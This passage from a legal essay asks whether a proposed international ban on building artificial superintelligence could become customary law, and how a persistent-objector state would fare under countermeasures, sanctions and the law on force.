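In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian organization where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a revised text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the same computing thresholds but replaces the worldwide agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), these two states would initially be the only members of the Executive Council and would decide by unanimous consensus. Other countries would join later, while the international community "seeks to persuade the holdouts".

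That design cannot begin if either the United States or China refuses. It requires both because Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but the agreement was not enforced elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. They would therefore expect a treaty among 120 states to achieve little by itself if a leading developer stayed out. Those states might still conclude one to control the chip supply and put pressure on the state that refused.

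In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that some states with a weaker but real ability to develop frontier AI stay out. An earlier and simpler proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, centres on a ban above an agreed computing threshold and leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations.

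### Which provisions could become custom

#### The general duty

The duty not to build superintelligence is the best candidate. It applies to everyone equally and requires no institution, so it resembles the general rules that the ICJ had in mind in *North Sea*. Governments have also begun to make statements that point towards it. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control. So far that is only a shared aim, and 22 states are a small part of the world.

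National laws would be stronger evidence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Two weeks later, the American senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A bill shows only what its sponsors want. If dozens of parliaments passed such laws, that would be state practice, but supporters of a customary rule would still need governments to say that international law required those laws.

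The general duty would be much weaker as custom than as treaty law. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the computing limits without the agency's permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. That presumption makes the ban enforceable, and it depends on the agency and the limits. Without it, a government accused under custom could answer that its companies' system is powerful but could not destroy humanity, which would be hard to disprove in advance. Most refusing states would probably make this argument before they mentioned persistent objection. The vaguer ban on work that "materially advances" towards superintelligence would cover more, but states would disagree about its meaning, as they did about "special circumstances" in 1969.

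The draft also has no provision on reservations. Under the Vienna Convention, a state could therefore join while excluding any part of the treaty not essential to its purpose, which slightly weakens the case for treating the treaty's rules as customary law.

#### Thresholds

A numerical limit such as 10²⁴ is a poor candidate for customary law, partly because the treaty lets officials change it. The agency's director can alter a threshold immediately for thirty days if delay would be dangerous, and the Executive Council can then keep the change in force. Customary law has no such procedure, so if 10²⁴ somehow became the customary limit and the agency lowered the treaty limit to 10²³, states outside the treaty would still be bound only by the old figure until general practice changed.

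The officials would need that power because a fixed amount of computing produces more capability every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. After fifteen years, the limit would have to be about 14 million times lower to exclude the same capability. The research restrictions are meant to stop the trend, but they would not bind a state outside the treaty, and any improved method that state published would work on everyone's chips.

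Recent disclosures make the problem look more urgent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. A commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models may well have used more. Either way, the amount of computing used in training is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it used to be.

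Developers have not agreed on a replacement. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed shared measures but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Radar Digital gives an example from his figures, in which three Claude models with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities because later training by trial and error had improved them. A limit on loss alone might encourage developers to do more of that later training.

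Anthropic would combine tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and estimates of how far AI is building its own successors, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. A regulator could work with this combination, but without an institution to tell them how, 193 governments are unlikely to apply it in the "virtually uniform" way that *North Sea* requires.

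#### Inspections and chip controls

The inspection system cannot realistically become customary law. It needs an agency with staff, a budget and a council, and a customary duty to admit inspectors would bind states that have no vote in that agency. The United States made a similar point about the seabed regime in 2025. Customary law has no members, so the restrictions on chip sales, which treat members and non-members differently, are an even worse fit.

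#### Why members might not want custom

Treaty members would also have reason to avoid describing the ban as customary law. A member that withdrew from the treaty would still be bound by any matching customary rule, and it would be too late for it to become a persistent objector. A government that valued its right to leave might therefore insist that it had accepted only a treaty obligation.

Members that declared the ban universal in order to bind one refusing state would also give up some of their own freedom to relax it. Most of the ban's advocates intend a halt that ends when development becomes safe. Finke expects limits to rise in stages, and recommends a fixed initial period after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising them. Members could agree among themselves to relax an ordinary customary rule, but states outside that agreement could still hold them to it.

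### A hypothetical: State A refuses from the first conference

The dates and numbers in this hypothetical are invented. States begin negotiating the treaty in March 2028. State A, one of the two leading developers of AI, attends the opening session, rejects the project and leaves. The others adopt the treaty in 2030. By 2032 it has 120 members, including State C, the other leading developer. State A and 72 other UN members remain outside it.

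#### March 2028: the first statement

No customary ban exists at this point, so State A's objection is in time, and its public statement satisfies the requirement of open objection. The content of the statement is harder to get right because, under the treaty's definition, objecting to the general duty means reserving a legal right to build a machine that could destroy humanity, which few foreign ministers would want to do publicly.

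The refusing state's objection should avoid the treaty's definition and reject, now and for the future, any customary ban on developing AI systems at any level of capability. If a minister instead said, "We have no intention of building such a system, but we reject these arbitrary limits on computing," the objection would cover only the computing thresholds, which were never likely to become custom, and not the general duty not to build such systems, which might. Denying any intention to build one also doesn't state a legal position.

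Suppose State A uses the better wording, and then repeats it in the General Assembly every year.

#### 2032: 120 members

A customary rule has probably still not formed. The members are doing what the treaty requires, so their restraint is weak evidence of custom. Most of the 72 other states outside the treaty could not build a frontier model anyway, and few have said anything about the law. State A is one of the two states most involved in the activity, so its dissent strengthens an already strong case that no rule exists. That is a better argument for State A than claiming an exemption as a persistent objector.

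State A should still keep objecting, and do so publicly. A scholar, in an account published by the University of Liverpool, describes urging the International Law Commission to state that no government can object privately or through confidential channels. On that view, objections State A made only in closed talks with State C would not count.

#### 2035: a deal with State C

State A now needs chips that only members can supply. It promises State C that for three years it will keep new training runs within the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and in return the agency approves a large sale.

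The promise does not necessarily end State A's objection. Accepting a limit by contract is different from admitting that the law already imposes it, as the Hong Kong majority recognized when it treated China's treaties as specific waivers of immunity. The payment even helps State A, because states rarely pay for a promise to do what the law already requires. It suggests that both governments thought State A was free to refuse. The promise also covers only a threshold for three years, not the general duty.

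The wording of the bargain's preamble could undermine State A's objection. State C might propose a preamble "recognizing that no state may lawfully develop superintelligence". If State A signed it, it would probably lose its exemption, or the chance of one, under Green's strict view of consistency. Under the International Law Commission's looser test, State A might keep either if it corrected the record quickly. It could avoid this argument with a clause saying that the deal neither reflects customary law nor contributes to it.

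If State A's parliament passed a domestic ban like the Sanders bill, the government could say it was restraining its own companies as a matter of policy and still deny that international law required the ban. It would have to say so when the ban passed, because other governments would otherwise cite the ban as practice supporting the rule.

#### 2038: the others declare the ban custom

By 2038, 45 of the 72 states outside the treaty have passed laws against building superintelligence, and their governments have said they consider it unlawful for any state to build it. Several have protested to State A on that ground. The General Assembly declares by 160 votes to one that the general duty is customary law. State A casts the one vote against and explains why.

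The supporters can now point to conduct by states that the treaty does not bind, together with statements about legal duty, which they could not do in 2032. State A can reply that 45 countries without the means to build superintelligence have given up nothing, and that one of the two states with the means has always refused. A court could decide for either side. But if no single state, even a leading one, has a veto, the 45 laws and the near-unanimous vote would probably be enough to establish the general duty, but they would not be enough to establish the figure of 10²⁴.

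State A's exemption then matters for the first time. If it has objected every year since 2028 and signed nothing that contradicts its position, it meets the requirements of openness, persistence, consistency and timeliness about as well as any state could. It would stay exempt only if it kept objecting after 2038 and the ban did not become peremptory.

If the state's record of objection were weaker, the outcome would depend on when the rule formed, which a court would decide only afterwards. For instance, the General Assembly might ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion in 2042, and the judges might date the rule to the 2038 declaration or to the wave of national laws a few years earlier.

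| State A's record | If the rule formed in 2034 | If the rule formed in 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects every year from 2028 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Objects from 2028, calls the ban existing law in the 2035 deal, objects again from 2036 | Bound | Arguably exempt, on the renewed objection |
| First objects in 2036 | Bound | Arguably exempt, on a short record |
| First objects in 2039 | Bound | Bound |

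Before the rule has formed, State A can recover from an act that contradicts its objection, though its record of objecting will be shorter and less convincing. But in 2035 its lawyers could not know whether the rule had formed, so they would have to treat every text as if it had.

A government that had opposed only the treaty, and did not mention custom until 2036, would be in much the same position as one that first objected in 2036. It could argue that its earlier speeches implied an objection to custom too. That argument would be easier to make if it had always rejected the ban itself than if it had complained only about the agency, the inspections or the cost.

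### A variant: a small state that hosts data centres

Now suppose that States A and C ratify, and State B is the only state determined to refuse. It has two million people, cheap electricity and no AI companies of its own, but it rents 20,000 H100s to foreign ones. In a month, those chips could perform about 25 times as many operations as the treaty allows for one training run.

Custom would form more easily without State B than without State A. State B could claim to be specially affected because it hosts data centres and would lose income. But other host countries would be specially affected too, and if they had joined the treaty or passed similar laws, State B's dissent would carry little weight.

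The five criteria are the same for a small state like State B, but harder to meet. Its foreign ministry may have nobody to read every draft resolution on AI. The International Law Commission does not expect a state to react on every occasion, but State B could rely on that only once its position was well known. State B also depends on foreign chip suppliers, who might require a government guarantee that their chips will be used "in accordance with the international prohibition on superintelligence". If State B signed, it might lose its exemption.

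If State B avoids these mistakes and is exempt, it may lawfully let the work take place on its territory. But the home states of the foreign companies working there are still bound. Under a duty modelled on Article I, those states would have to stop their companies from doing abroad what they may not do at home, so far as the companies remain within their jurisdiction. The exemption would therefore help only State B's own companies, which would still need chips, engineers and customers from countries bound by the ban.

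State B could still seriously damage the treaty. Finke considers a non-signatory that starts far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, in time to stay ahead. He also thinks a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which the Vienna Convention accepts, in narrow conditions, as a ground for leaving a treaty.

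On this reasoning, the twelve months' notice in the original draft would be too slow, but a shorter period would make it easier for one small host to set off a series of withdrawals. Any customary ban would still bind the states that left. But if enough of them resumed development and claimed a right to do so, State B's example would have weakened the custom itself, which its objection could not do.

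### What an exemption would be worth

#### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. For example, State C might suspend a treaty on air services and refuse to let State A's airlines land. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must respond to an actual breach and be proportionate to the injury. Before taking them, a state must normally call on the other to comply.

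If State A is exempt, developing superintelligence breaches no rule that binds it, so other states cannot take countermeasures for that. If State C did so, it would violate the air treaty, and State A could respond with countermeasures. This protection is the main legal benefit of an exemption. State A could still face countermeasures for breaking another rule, such as the duty to prevent serious harm to other states.

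If State A is bound, many states could probably respond to a breach. Under the 2001 articles, if a breach radically changes the position of all the states to which an obligation is owed, each of them counts as injured. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, and a ban on superintelligence would fit well. Each state would act at its own risk, because no court is likely to have ruled on State A's status in advance, so even a doubtful claim to exemption could make cautious governments hesitate.

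#### Retorsion

An exemption gives State A no protection against retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. Other states may expel diplomats, cancel aid, refuse visas or stop selling chips without showing that State A has broken any law. The draft treaty's presumption against chip sales to outsiders depends on this freedom. Aguirre wants every country to exclude AI companies from its market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements, and a country could apply that condition to State A's companies whether or not State A is exempt under customary law.

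The main agreement of the World Trade Organization generally forbids members to restrict exports to one another, with an exception for essential security interests. If State A is a member, a chip embargo counts as retorsion only if that exception or another covers it. Otherwise the embargo breaches trade law. Its defenders might then try to justify it as a countermeasure, but they could not do so if State A were exempt.

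Retorsion could still harm a leading developer more than a legal finding against it. The loss of foreign chips would affect State A long before any court ruled. How severe the harm was would depend on whether State A could make its own chips, regardless of its position under customary law.

#### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can order sanctions if it determines that a situation threatens international peace, without finding that anyone broke the law. Its binding decisions rest on the UN Charter, a treaty that State A has joined, so State A's persistent objection to a customary rule does not exempt it from them.

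The Council has used this power to impose general duties before. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to control its chip clusters and could reproduce the treaty's thresholds, even though they had never become customary law.

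Each of the five permanent members can veto such a resolution. If State A is one of them, it can block sanctions for as long as it wants, whether or not it is exempt. State B has no veto and would need a permanent member to use one on its behalf. In this respect, a small state's exemption is worth much less than a large one's, because the Council could quickly override it.

#### Force

Other states may not bomb State A's data centres, whether or not it is exempt. Countermeasures may not involve force, and the Charter prohibits force except with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defence against an armed attack. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on self-defence in Article XII, on the grounds that a threat so large and so fast may require pre-emptive action. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack. But training a model is not an attack, and using force out of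 fear of the result would stretch the exception well beyond what most states have accepted.

MIRI describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have, and notes that the later text allows force only in emergencies or after the alternatives have failed. Those limits would reduce the harm, but they do not supply a legal basis for force. Members can agree not to complain when one of them acts against another under the treaty, but they cannot waive State A's right to be free from attack.

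The law on cyber operations is less clear. If State C remotely disabled a training cluster without damaging anything, some lawyers would not call the operation force. State C could then defend it as a countermeasure, provided State A was bound by the ban and the operation was proportionate and reversible. That defence would fail if State A was exempt, so an exemption might matter more in a dispute over a cyber operation than in one over air strikes.

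Article XII could also give State A an argument against the whole treaty. The prohibition of aggression is peremptory, so a treaty that conflicted with it would be void, and Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not allow the offending clause to be severed to save the rest. Judges would try to avoid that result by reading Article XII to permit only the force that the Charter already allows. On that reading, the military provisions give members no new rights, so negotiators could leave them out without losing anything.
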